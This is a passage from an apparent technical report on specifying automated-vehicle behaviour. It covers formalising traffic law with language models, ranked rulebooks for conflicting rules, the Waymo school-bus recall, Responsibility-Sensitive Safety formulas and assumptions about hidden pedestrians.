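The most informative test so far is *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026). It used four language models to translate each of 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, averaging 273 words, into a formula. All four formulas had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% for a standard set of short robot instructions averaging nine words. The system then finds specific sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids, uses models to check them against the legal text, and returns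 the results for revision. After several rounds, the formulas converged for 107 of the 108 sections.

Convergence does not guarantee a correct formula. For each law, the researchers took one shortest sequence of events that the final formula forbade and checked whether the law also forbade it. One formula was trivially true, so no sequence could violate it. Of the other 106, 89 (84%) passed. This is a minimum check, because a formula that correctly forbids one sequence could still allow others that the law forbids.

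Virginia drivers must pull over for an emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". The formula for this rule handles the exception for police directions well, but it expresses the time limit only as "eventually", so a car that blocked an ambulance for five minutes and then pulled over would satisfy it.

The most common failure was missing vocabulary. A language model had drawn up a list of 352 basic terms, and when a law needed a term that was not on the list, the resulting formula was vague. For example, the section on aggressive driving describes several behaviours, including speeding and following too closely, but its formula was just "never drive aggressively".

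*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 could translate into logic 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. A plain prompt with examples got 60% of them right. Accuracy rose to 75% when the prompt made the model name who must do what, and then describe the scene, before writing any logic. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a stronger model would probably do better. But no translator can find in a statute a number that its drafters left out, so people still have to settle how many seconds count as "following too closely".

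### Rulebooks

When many rules apply, some will conflict. A team at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed handling these conflicts with a rulebook, which has two parts (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019).

The first is a set of rules, each of which gives every possible outcome a violation score. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse breach. Their example is a speed limit of 45 km/h. A score of 0 or 1 would be nearly useless, because once the car had to exceed the limit for some good reason, 50 km/h would score the same as 90. Multiplying the time spent above the limit by the size of the excess gives longer or faster speeding a worse score. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes.

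The second part is an order of priority, which need not be complete. One rule may rank above another, two may rank equally, or two may be unranked relative to each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. Where two rules are unranked, the outcomes may not be comparable, and the manufacturer is free to choose between them. A regulator can therefore fix a few priorities at the top and leave the rest to manufacturers.

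A priority order resolves the earlier example of the girl at the crossing and the ambulance behind the car. "Do not hit anyone" ranks first, "make way for an ambulance" second and "give way to people waiting to cross" third. While the girl waits, the car makes way for the ambulance. If she steps out, not hitting her takes priority under the same order.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with a similar list. Its twelve rules start with the vehicle's physical limits and then collisions. The third makes the car move aside and slow down for a nearby ambulance. Keeping in lane is sixth, speed limits come lower, and comfort and punctuality are at the bottom. In a simulated junction, the car shifted over to let an ambulance by, returned to its lane and later braked hard for a driver who cut in. None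 of the rules is specific to pedestrians, so the list would need additions before it suited a city street.

In 2019 nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They thought every priority below human safety was open to debate, and that engineers should not be the ones to settle priorities concerning safety and liability.

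One of their experiments shows why. A car doing 34 km/h meets two vehicles, one of them coming the wrong way down the car's own lane, and cannot stop in time. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the team ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault above collisions caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. The people in both vehicles would probably prefer the slower collision, though a company's lawyers might prefer the ranking by fault.

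### Three ways past a cyclist

Choosing an order is difficult even when nobody is about to crash. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 15 km/h, with the outer end of the handlebar 1 m from the kerb. The lane is 3.5 m wide and has a solid centre line. The car behind is 2 m wide and would otherwise do 30 km/h, and the next place where it may legally cross the line is 250 m ahead. The opposite lane is empty. The planner has three candidate paths:

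- Path A follows the cyclist for 250 m, which takes 60 seconds instead of 30.
- Path B squeezes past inside the lane and leaves the cyclist half a metre.
- Path C crosses the line by 1 m and leaves the cyclist 1.5 m.

Path B respects the line, at least if the line works as it does in one of the German rules that Zin and colleagues used, which bans using the oncoming lane to overtake and not overtaking as such. With three rules, the violation scores are:

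| Rule | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance: metres short of 1.5 m | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solid line: metres over it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Progress: seconds lost | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Under strict priority, the planner compares paths on the top rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. If the order is clearance, line, progress, the first rule eliminates path B, the second eliminates path C, and the car follows the cyclist. If the order is clearance, progress, line, the car takes path C. If the order is line, progress, clearance, it takes path B and squeezes past the cyclist, the worst of the three choices. Censi and colleagues found a similar reversal in planning tests for a Renault Zoe passing a stationary vehicle. The car crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first, but stayed in its lane and passed closer when lane keeping ranked first.

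Strict priority has a weakness: no gain on a lower-ranked rule can justify even a small violation of a higher one. A car that ranks staying behind a solid line above making progress would follow a cyclist for an hour, while one with the opposite ranking would cross the line to save one second.

A weighted sum avoids this by adding all the scores into one total, and the car takes the path with the lowest. Let each metre of missing clearance add 100, each metre over the line 20 and each second lost 1. Path A then totals 30, path B 100 and path C 20, so the car crosses the line. If the wait were only 10 seconds, path A would total 10 and the car would stay behind. Both choices seem sensible, but the same weights can also select a dangerous path. Suppose the next passing place is 1 km away, so that following takes 120 seconds, and oncoming traffic rules out path C. Path A now totals 120 and path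 B still totals 100, so the car passes the cyclist with only half a metre of clearance because the time lost by waiting outweighs the danger.

The developer could raise the weight on clearance, but a longer road would bring the problem back. Halder and colleagues similarly complain that weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misread and need a lot of tuning. Formally, the two methods are the extremes of a rulebook. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) both explain that a weighted sum corresponds to giving every rule the same rank, and strict priority to ranking all the rules one above another.

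A compromise is to split the progress rule in two, ranking delay beyond 20 seconds above the rule against crossing the line and ordinary delay below it. The order is then collisions, clearance, long delay, line, ordinary delay. The car stays behind if the wait would be 10 seconds and crosses the line if it would be 30. If traffic is coming the other way, it waits however long that takes, because clearance still outranks everything except collisions. This order gives sensible behaviour in all three cases, but someone still has to justify the 20-second threshold.

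Strict priority also lets tiny differences decide between paths. A path with 1.49 m of clearance loses to one with 1.50 m even if the second is worse in every other way, and no sensor is that accurate. Halder and colleagues sort most violation scores into bands, so that two paths in the same band tie and the next rule decides. They did this mainly for speed, because it lets a single optimisation handle the whole ranked list. On 1,750 test scenarios, their planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for working through the rules one at a time.

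The right order may also depend on where the car is. *ScenicRules* (2026) puts rules into groups that a developer can reorder for different driving contexts, and adds an algorithm that swaps groups until the ranking matches people's judgements of sample drives as closely as possible. This is a reasonable way to balance comfort against progress, but it's less suitable for setting clearance around cyclists, because the people judging the drives may be used to passing too close.

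### Breaking a rule for good reason

Path C breaks the law in many places, but it might not in Britain. One specialist interviewed by Suryana and colleagues pointed out that drivers there may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, and 15 km/h is about 9.3 mph. If that exception applies, the developer writes it into the "if" part of the line rule, the violation score is zero, and there is no conflict to resolve. Many apparent conflicts between a norm and common sense should disappear in the same way once someone reads the whole law.

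For those that remain, an expert group advising the European Commission offered a starting point in 2020. It said that traffic rules are a means to road safety, not an end in themselves. It asked policymakers to work out when to change a rule, when to let an automated vehicle break it, and when the vehicle should hand the decision to a human. Handing over the decision is of little use in a driverless taxi unless remote staff can decide in time. Suryana and colleagues observe that the group's guidance on dilemmas is for unavoidable crashes, and so does not fully cover everyday cases like the cyclist.

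In the researchers' own interviews, several of the 18 specialists said that the car behind the cyclist should overtake across the double yellow lines, because staying behind could frustrate other drivers, create new risks and make the cyclist nervous. Only one, the group's sole specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said that it should stay behind. The researchers drew three guidelines from the answers. Safety always comes first. When strict legality conflicts with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car may do what is practical if safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, with limited and justified exceptions.

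The second guideline seems too permissive. It would let the car commit an offence so that a passenger arrives on time, provided the car judged the offence safe, and that judgement is least reliable where highway engineers paint solid lines. To pass this cyclist, the car must gain about 20 m at a relative speed of 15 km/h, which takes 4.8 seconds. In that time the car travels 40 m, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 67 m. The opposite lane therefore has to be empty for at least 107 m, and a bend or the brow of a hill may hide part of that distance.

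Breaking a road rule is easier to defend when it serves the rule's own purpose or protects someone from harm, as when a car crosses a line to avoid a fallen rider, than when it is merely convenient. If thousands of cars have good reason to cross the same line, it is better to change the rule, which is the expert group's first remedy. Britain's draft principles are consistent with this, since they start from compliance with traffic law and the Highway Code.

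### Waymo and the school buses

In the best-documented real case, the car broke an important rule because its software gave way to a less important one. American school buses carry flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on and off. As Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, notes, passing a bus with its signals on is a serious offence in all 50 states. The rule is also easy to formalise:

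G( bus signals on ∧ stopped for bus → (stay stopped W bus signals off) )

Virginia has such a law, and Saha and colleagues found that their system captured its "until" correctly.

Waymo's cars often stopped for school buses but then drove on too early. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases in the city between May and 11 November 2025. Video showed a Waymo crossing a double yellow line in at least three of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. The agency thought other cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

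Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district's police chief told CNN that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. The district published its videos on 1 December, after a twentieth citation, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*.

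Waymo filed a voluntary recall that month for 3,067 vehicles. No car had to go back to a workshop, because the company had already sent out a software update by 17 November. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car would stop for a school bus, but its software would then determine that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car would drive on while the signals were still flashing.

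Two separate mistakes could produce this behaviour. The rules may have been ranked wrongly, so that "do not hold up priority vehicles" overrode "stay stopped until the signals go off". Or "in the way" may have been defined wrongly. A bus that has stopped to let children off is not trying to go anywhere, so a car waiting for it is not in its way, and under a correct definition the bus would not have triggered a conflict between the rules. The ranking would matter in a real conflict, such as when an ambulance comes up behind the waiting car. The documents describe the behaviour but not the code, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's planner contains explicit ranked rules at all. A learned planner that had come to make room for buses could behave similarly.

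Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt, and that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars passed. But the law makes drivers wait for a stopped bus because a child walking in front of it is hidden from passing cars until the last moment. Even a collision-avoidance system that reacts perfectly to what it can see does not replace that rule.

The recall may also not cover the whole problem. It applies to software released from 20 August 2025, but the Atlanta cases began in May, so at least one car seems to have passed a bus before the faulty version existed. This suggests there is an older cause as well.

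Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, though the statement KSAT quoted gave no rates for either. Austin officials counted at least five violations after Waymo told them the software was fixed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, and Wilkins cites a CBS report of at least one after 17 November. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

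In November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether the recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said every affected car had the fix. The agency wants to know what caused the incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If the improvement is real, it took several months longer than the company first claimed. But a car is cited only if somebody records it, and schools were closed for part of that period, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a count of violations from Waymo's logs. The formula above would make violations easy to count, since each car's cameras should show whether the bus signals were still on when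 it moved off.

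## Setting what the car must assume about people it sees and cannot see

A parked van can hide a child as well as a stopped school bus can, but it gives no warning, and no traffic law requires drivers to stop for it. The speed at which an automated car passes the van depends on an assumption about who might be behind the van, whether or not anybody wrote that assumption down.

Developers set bounds on how fast and how suddenly they assume other people may move, and make sure that the car can avoid a collision with anyone who stays within them. If the planner allowed for anyone leaping into the road at any moment and at any speed, the car couldn't drive down a street with people on it. If it treated this as impossible, the car would pass every van at the speed limit and sooner or later hit somebody. The bounds determine the size of the safety envelope, and developers accept the risk that someone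 will move faster or more suddenly than the bounds allow.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known scheme of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presented it as a mathematical reading of the duty of care in negligence law. Human drivers can't allow for the extreme worst case either, so they make reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave. RSS turns those assumptions into formulas, starting from five rules:

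1. Do not run into the back of someone.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way, because others have to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

The first rule leads to the minimum distance formula. One car is following another, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The rear car, at its worst, is still speeding up until it reacts, and then brakes only moderately. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

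d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero, if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ (the Greek letter rho), the rear car's response time;
- a, the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b_min, the least braking that the rear car will then apply;
- b_max, the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

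The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the fourth is the distance the front car covers while braking.

The formula's result depends heavily on the chosen values. *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (Gassmann, Dey and colleagues, 2022), from Intel's research labs, compares several sets. A cautious set, from a Chinese transport standard, has a response time of 0.2 s, acceleration of 1.8 m/s², and braking of 3.6 m/s² for the rear car and 6.1 m/s² for the front one. An "assertive" set cuts the response time to 0.1 s and raises the rear car's braking to 6.0 m/s². With both cars at 50 km/h, the formula gives a gap of 15.2 m for the first set and 2.1 m for the second.

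When the gap shrinks below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again. The proof assumes that the rear car starts with a safe gap. It can't hit the car in front unless the gap first becomes unsafe, and at that moment the gap is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies. The rear car can also run the calculation separately for each road user and obey the strictest limit, so a crowded street adds calculations without making them more difficult.

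### People in plain view

For pedestrians, RSS uses different values and also takes into account the routes a person might take and who has priority. In a residential street, where RSS gives pedestrians priority, a person standing in the road might set off in any direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of 0.5 s and a pedestrian who speeds up and slows down at 2 m/s². The person moves 25 cm and reaches 1 m/s in that time, then takes another 25 cm to stop. The car must therefore be able to stay outside a circle of 50 cm radius around the person's starting point.

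For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 m with the same values, which seems to be a mistake. The runner covers 1.4 m plus 0.25 m during the delay and needs 3.6 m to stop, a total of about 5.2 m.

On a road with a pavement, RSS gives cars priority and lets them assume that nobody on the pavement will suddenly run out. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar "principle of trust" in German law, but it covers only adults who show no clear sign of impaired judgement. Under RSS, a woman standing at the kerb with her phone therefore doesn't limit the car's speed until she steps out. The car must then stop if it still can, and if it can't, it is not responsible for hitting her.

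This avoids having to guess what the pedestrian intends, but only by assuming that she will stay where she is. A car that did no more than RSS requires could pass her at 50 km/h, and would probably fall short of Britain's draft principle on potential hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the limits for extreme cases, as a backstop for a planner that would normally drive more gently. But a maker that met only those limits could still claim to follow RSS.

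### People the car cannot see

Occlusion is harder because the car cannot measure a person it cannot see. The strictest approach assumes that every hidden place contains someone moving at the worst possible speed. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies this to a child running at 10 km/h from behind a row of parked cars. A front camera would first see the child when the car was 0.3 m short of the child's path. The car would need more than 0.4 m to stop from 1 m/s, so it would have to drive slower than that, even with 5 m between it and the parked cars. Mobileye calls such driving "too defensive". The argument relies on the assumption that a runner needs 15 m to stop. If a runner needs 5.2 m, it still holds when the car is 5 m from the parked cars, but not at 6 m, because the child could then stop before reaching the car's path.

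RSS therefore lets the car rule out behaviour that RSS classes as unreasonable, which in the 2017 paper includes a hidden pedestrian rushing into the road. Mobileye's later document adds two conditions that a car must meet to avoid responsibility for hitting someone who was hidden. The car must not speed up after the person comes into view, and must then brake. Its average speed between the person coming into view and the impact must also be lower than the pedestrian's.

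Graubohm and colleagues, engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, found this contradictory. Since people walk at about 5 km/h, the second condition can require a car to drive at less than 10 km/h beside parked vehicles before anyone has appeared, although Mobileye had dismissed very slow driving there as too defensive. They also objected that RSS is mainly a way to exclude responsibility and doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a strong objection, because a pedestrian hit at 40 km/h is hurt just as badly if she is at fault under the model.

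### Who chooses the numbers

RSS shows which values a planner needs but doesn't set them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought regulators should set them, because the values determine what every driver, human or automated, may assume about everyone else.

IEEE, an engineering body that publishes technical standards, took a first step with IEEE 2846-2022. The standard applies to any safety model, not only RSS, and requires developers to make assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of others. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. The standard describes common driving situations and lists which movements need a bound in each. For a car driving alongside a pedestrian, these include the pedestrian's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. When someone is crossing ahead,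 they include walking speed and how quickly the person can change direction. Another list covers road users who may be hidden at a junction.

The standard contains no values for these bounds, and the candidate values in IEEE's companion review of 30 technical documents vary widely. Pedestrians averaged 1.5 m/s on one set of crossings, joggers in a laboratory reached 4.0 m/s, and the highest figure for someone running across the road at a junction was 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* points out that the standard also leaves regulators or manufacturers to decide how the operational design domain should affect the assumptions.

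Regulators have set few of these assumptions. In 2022 IEEE knew of only two in any regulation, both about cars braking in a lane. Under the UN rules of 2026, manufacturers in practice pick the bounds themselves and defend them in their safety cases. IEEE has since published a guide to finding and checking values, IEEE 3321, and an amendment to the standard that covers lane changes and more types of road user. According to an IEEE status report (2026), the working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators attend only as occasional observers.

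A company can look for the values in recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) used nearly three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, picked out every case that matched one of the standard's situations, and took the highest value as the bound. In 4,416 cases of a car passing a pedestrian, the highest sideways speed was 0.22 m/s. A car that relied on this figure could pass half a metre from people at full speed, since anyone moving at 0.22 m/s would need more than two seconds to reach it.

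The figure shouldn't be used that way. The researchers defined this situation as one in which the two paths never meet, so anybody who stepped into the road would be classed as a crossing pedestrian and excluded from the sample. Even without that exclusion, seeing no sudden steps in 4,416 cases would be compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 1,500 (at 95% confidence), and a city fleet passes 1,500 people very quickly.

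In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), the developer first chooses how rare an event must be before the car may ignore it. The developer then lists the situations in the operational design domain, estimates how often each occurs per hour of driving, and sets bounds on what the car must assume so that cases outside them occur at the chosen rate. Suppose someone emerges from behind a parked vehicle once in 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of those people moves faster than 4 m/s. If the chosen rate is once in 100,000 hours, the bound is 4 m/s.

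The percentage of cases an assumption must cover can matter more than the data. Gassmann and colleagues asked what speed a car on a motorway should assume for a slower vehicle hidden ahead. From one set of recordings, they got 87 km/h to cover 99.73% of cases, 68 km/h for 99.99% and 20 km/h for 99.9999%. A regulator could reasonably set the percentage, which is a judgement about acceptable risk, and leave manufacturers to measure speeds on their own roads.

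### The speed past a parked van

Graubohm and colleagues worked out what such assumptions do to a car's speed in a city street. They treated every hiding place big enough for a person as if it contained one who was about to cross. The car must be able to stop before reaching that person's line, which turns the stopping distance formula around to give a speed:

v = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

where s is the distance to the point where the paths would cross, t is the reaction time and a is the braking. The limit applies only if the person could reach the car's path before the front of the car has gone by.

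The example assumptions are moderate. The pedestrian walks at 1.6 m/s, the car takes 1 s to react, and it brakes at 6.5 m/s², which an ordinary car can manage on most dry roads. In the first simulation, a car on a 50 km/h road passes a large parked recreational vehicle, leaving a 1 m gap. The car has to start slowing about 20 m before the parked vehicle and, for a short stretch, drive slower than 1 m/s.

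In the second, oncoming traffic leaves a 2.1 m wide car 32.5 cm of clearance as it passes three such vehicles in a 30 km/h street. The table gives the results, including those for an "extreme" version that assumes sprinting pedestrians, black ice and slow reactions.

| | Hiding places ignored | Example assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed limit calculated | none | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
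| Average speed while passing | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

So even with moderate assumptions, the car almost stops beside each vehicle and still isn't safe against a child who runs. Graubohm and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case. Roof sensors can see over a small car with a low bonnet, and a wider gap raises the limit a lot or removes it. The 1 s reaction time is also long. With 2 m to go, the formula gives 6 km/h for a car that reacts in 1 s and 13 km/h for one that reacts in 0.3 s. A car that reacts sooner could therefore drive faster, though still more slowly than most human drivers.

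They didn't propose that cars should drive like this. They concluded that either cities remove the hiding places, for instance by changing the street layout, or the public accepts that some of these collisions will continue. In their view, developers should not make that decision alone.

### A runner from behind a van

This example shows where the danger lies and how a lower speed helps. A man runs out from behind a van at 3 m/s and is 1 m from the car's path when he comes into view. The car is travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 7 m/s².

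The man reaches the car's path in 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 s. In that time the car travels 2.8 m, 2.5 m before the brakes act and 0.3 m as they begin to slow it. If he appears less than 2.8 m ahead of the bumper, the front of the car passes before he gets there, though he may run into its side. With these values the car needs 7.5 m to stop, as in the earlier example, so it stops short of him if he appears farther away than that. Between 2.8 and 7.5 m, the car hits him if he freezes in front of it. If he keeps running, he clears a 2 m wide car one second after he appears, so the car hits him only if he appears between 2.8 and 6.6 m ahead.

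At 15 km/h (4.17 m/s), the car covers 1.4 m before he reaches its path and needs 2.5 m to stop, so the range shrinks to between 1.4 and 2.5 m. The table also includes the same calculation for a car that passes 1 m farther out.

| Speed | Runner's distance from the car's path | Car hits him if he appears | Length of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1 m | 2.8–7.5 m ahead | 4.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 2 m | 5.1–7.5 m ahead | 2.4 m |
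| 15 km/h | 1 m | 1.4–2.5 m ahead | 1.1 m |
| 15 km/h | 2 m | 2.3–2.5 m ahead | 0.2 m |

Halving the speed cuts the length of the range by three quarters, but the slower car takes twice as long to cover each metre. The car hits the man if he appears within a window of 0.56 s at 30 km/h, or 0.27 s at 15 km/h. If he is equally likely to run out at any moment, halving the speed roughly halves the chance of hitting him. The remaining collisions are also less severe. At 30 km/h, the car hits him at more than 24 km/h if he appears between 2.8 and 4.3 m ahead. American adults hit at 24 km/h face a 10% risk of serious injury, and a car travelling at 15 km/h cannot hit him that fast.

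Slowing down for one van adds little time. Driving 20 m at 15 instead of 30 km/h takes an extra 2.4 s, and slowing down and speeding up again at a comfortable 2 m/s² adds about 1 s. If vans line the whole street, the trip takes two extra minutes per kilometre, and a taxi that always drove like that would lose passengers and hold up the traffic behind it. Moving out by a metre halves the range without adding time, but is only possible if the road is wide enough and nobody is coming the other way.

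No practical speed removes the range altogether. To do so, the car would have to stop before the man had covered his 1 m, which leaves only 0.033 s for braking after its 0.3 s reaction. Braking at 7 m/s², it could stop in that time only from 7 × 0.033 = 0.23 m/s or less, which is under 1 km/h.

### Worst cases and likelihoods

These calculations give the same result for a van on an empty industrial estate at 3 a.m. as for a van outside a cinema as the audience leaves. A human driver would slow down more for the second. Researchers have tried to make cars do the same by estimating how likely it is that somebody will emerge. In *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021) estimated this from visible clues such as the number of parked cars, the number of people about and the distance to the nearest crossing.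 In simulation their controller was safer and more comfortable than the alternatives they compared it with, but they had chosen the weight of each clue by rule of thumb.

More recent work also uses maps. In *Risk assessment for autonomous vehicles in occluded areas*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Hellring (2025) place imaginary "phantom" road users in hidden areas where the map makes them plausible. Their program predicts the phantoms' paths and calculates the probability that a phantom will reach each square of a grid around the car within a set time. They argue that unrealistic phantoms are themselves a danger, because a car that drives too cautiously for no visible reason can cause accidents. They tested the method on four recorded and two artificial scenes and judged the results mainly by inspection, which shows that the predicted movements look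 sensible but not that the probabilities are right.

Recent worst-case methods try to make the car less timid without giving up the guarantee against collisions. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) tracks everywhere a hidden road user could be. That region grows over time, because the person could be moving, and shrinks whenever the sensors find a place empty. The planner also takes into account what the car will see next. It can approach a blocked corner with one plan ready in case somebody appears and another in case nobody does, so the car need not brake now for a person it will be able to rule out a moment later. In a difficult simulated scene, the car drove efficiently and the guarantee held. Even with such planning, guaranteeing no collision with a runner 1 m away, like the man behind the van, requires the car to crawl, leave a wider gap or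 assume a lower top running speed.

Likelihood methods have the opposite weakness. They allow normal speeds but require accurate estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose the chance of hitting a person at any one van is one in 10 million. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, and passes ten such vans per mile would hit two people a week on average. If the true chance is one in a million, it would hit 20, and a few scenes or a simulator could not have revealed the difference. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), for example, reports how often its planner avoids a collision with five kinds of simulated pedestrian, one of which rushes out when the car is already close. That rate depends on the proportions of the five kinds in the simulation, and nobody has measured the proportions on real streets.

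Both the worst-case and the likelihood-based approach rely on probability. In a worst-case method with a runner's speed of 4 m/s, somebody judged the probability once, when choosing 4 m/s, and the car applies that figure everywhere. A likelihood-based car makes a new estimate at every van, which wastes less time but is harder to inspect. A sensible compromise would be to fix a speed limit for a given gap and sight line, and let the estimated likelihood lower the car's speed below that limit but never raise it above.

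Estimates of risk also help after the person has appeared. In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) built a test car that generates several braking and steering manoeuvres when it predicts a collision, then picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. The estimate allows for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian. In tests with the car, steering within the lane avoided some collisions that braking alone could not, and when a collision was unavoidable, it could turn a frontal impact into a glancing one. Steering would shorten the range in the table, but only where the lane leaves room to swerve.

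### What a proof of safety is worth

The proofs behind RSS are mathematically sound, and the criticism concerns their assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the following-distance part with a theorem prover and confirmed that the model rules out collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies and there may be a crash. Their broader result, that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules, offers little assurance about someone who runs out without looking.

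Koç and colleagues consider it a mistake to prove safety by assuming limits on what other people can physically do, because any limit will sometimes be too strict and sometimes too loose. They also object that models based on blame can fail to compensate for other people's errors, with results that may be morally wrong. The second objection is only partly fair to RSS, whose fifth rule requires a car to avoid a collision that somebody else is causing, if it safely can. But that rule takes effect only once the danger is visible, so it doesn't make the car slow down beside the van, where slowing down would have helped most.

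The proofs also assume that the car has detected everyone in view. IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from the scope of its standard, and states that following it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. A car can comply with every formula in this section and still hit a crouching man because it mistook him for a bag of rubbish.

No road user can guarantee absolute safety. A car boxed in by others on a motorway, for example, can't stop them from hitting it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) therefore argues that some behaviour of others has to be excluded, and that a car can still guarantee not to cause a collision itself within the next second or two. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the alternative, showing safety by mileage alone, is worse because the count would have to restart after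 any change to the planning software.

Some exclusions are unavoidable, but that doesn't show that a particular exclusion is acceptable. To judge that, somebody has to compare the assumptions with what people actually do. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses its proof to derive monitors that report when a simulated car's behaviour departs from the model. A fleet could apply the same idea on the road and record every pedestrian who moved faster or turned more sharply than the planner allowed for. Such events would be far more common than collisions, so a manufacturer or regulator could find out within weeks whether a bound of 3 m/s was too low for a given city. The record would leave out people the sensors missed.

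## Negotiating with pedestrians at crossings

At a crossing, the pedestrian and the car react to each other, and a bound on how fast the pedestrian may move leaves this out. A pedestrian may step out because the car has slowed, and the car may have slowed because she looked up from her phone. A planner that ignores this interaction can stop unnecessarily, while one that assumes too much of it will drive at people on the assumption that they will move.

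### The freezing robot problem

The unnecessary stop is easiest to understand with small robots. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described it in 2010 as the freezing robot problem, and Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, worked out the full argument:

1. The planner predicts each person's path separately, from that person's position and speed.
2. The predictions get vaguer the further ahead they reach. If a walker's speed is uncertain by 0.5 m/s, then in four seconds she could be anywhere within 2 m of the expected spot.
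3. The planner rejects every path that crosses a place where somebody might be.
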